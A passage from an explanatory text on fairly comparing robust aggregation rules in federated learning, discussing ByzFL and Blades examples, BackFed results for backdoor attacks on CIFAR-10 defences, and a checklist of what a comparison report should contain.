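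The worked example in a later release of ByzFL uses a single seed, 42, and prints the test accuracy every 100 steps. Accuracy was 93.2% at step 300, 85.9% at step 400 and 95.4% at step 500. These swings are much larger than most differences between rules on clean data, so a user who adapts the example for a comparison should add seeds and choose in advance which step to report.

Blades (2024) starts an experiment from a file in a folder of "tuned examples" and runs it through Ray Tune, a library that can search over settings and repeat trials. This makes it practical to tune two rules equally, but a ready-made file does not guarantee equal tuning. Before comparing the rules, the user should find out which one the file's settings were chosen for and run the same search for both. The user should check the file's seeds and attacks in the same way.

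*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test of 17 defences and 14 attacks that plant hidden triggers. In its main experiments, attackers control 10% of the devices and take part whenever the server happens to sample them. The defences keep their original settings where possible, and all those with a server learning rate set it to 0.1.

In a separate test with averaging, Dao and colleagues found that a low server learning rate made the trigger take hold more slowly but last longer. They recommend values between 0.4 and 0.6, so the persistence they report at 0.1 might differ at those rates.

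Their results on CIFAR-10 for a trigger with a fixed pattern show how much the choice of statistic matters. Every column except the fourth gives the percentage of images with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's class. Lower is better in all columns.

| Rule | Average over the last 30 attacked rounds | Highest in any round | Rounds above 50% after the attack ended | Average when all attackers strike in one round with enlarged updates |
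|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58.2 | 70.5 | 263 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 90.9 | 6 | 49.8 |
| Geometric median | 81.0 | 95.9 | 70 | 23.3 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 20.2 | 0 | 75.8 |

Under repeated attacks, the median is about level with the mean on the average, but clearly worse on the maximum and far better on how soon the trigger fades. The geometric median is 23 points worse than the mean under repeated attacks but 76 points better when the attackers attack only once. The tables give one value per combination and no measure of spread, so the 1.3-point difference between the mean and the median could easily be chance, though the 76-point difference is probably real.

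Dao and colleagues also save computation by starting from a shared model. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with averaging for 2,000 rounds, then switched to each defence for 300 rounds without an attack, 300 under attack and 300 after the attack ended. For eight rules and five attacks, this takes 2,000 + 40 × 900 = 38,000 rounds. Training every combination from scratch for 2,000 rounds and then testing it for 600 would take 104,000. A team could use the saved rounds for more seeds, but if every run starts from the same model, the results apply only to that model and to servers that switch from averaging partway through training. The team could use several starting models to check whether the ranking depends on the starting model.

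### What a report should contain

A reader can check a comparison of aggregation rules if the report contains the following:

- The exact form of both rules, including the device weights and parameters such as the trimming share, because a weighted and an unweighted version can differ as much as two rules do.
- The settings tried for each rule, the number of trials, and the data and seeds used to choose among them, because a more thorough search can produce a lead by itself.
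- The corruption rate by device count and by data weight, and how often each round exceeded the rule's limit, because the same nominal rate can describe very different attacks.
- Every attack tried, with its strength at each rate, because leaving out one attack can reverse the ranking.
- The list of seeds, what each one controls, and which of them served for tuning or screening, because only unused seeds give an unbiased final test.
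- The result of every run with its seed, including failed runs, because readers need these to calculate paired differences and failure rates.
- The stopping rule, the checkpoint reported and the cost of each run, because a rule can lead at one point in training and trail at another.
- The number of comparisons made and which of them the team planned in advance, because readers can't correct for tests they don't know about.
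- The code and software versions, because a description can hide mistakes. Dao and colleagues found, for example, that one published attack used the same data to train its trigger and to test it.
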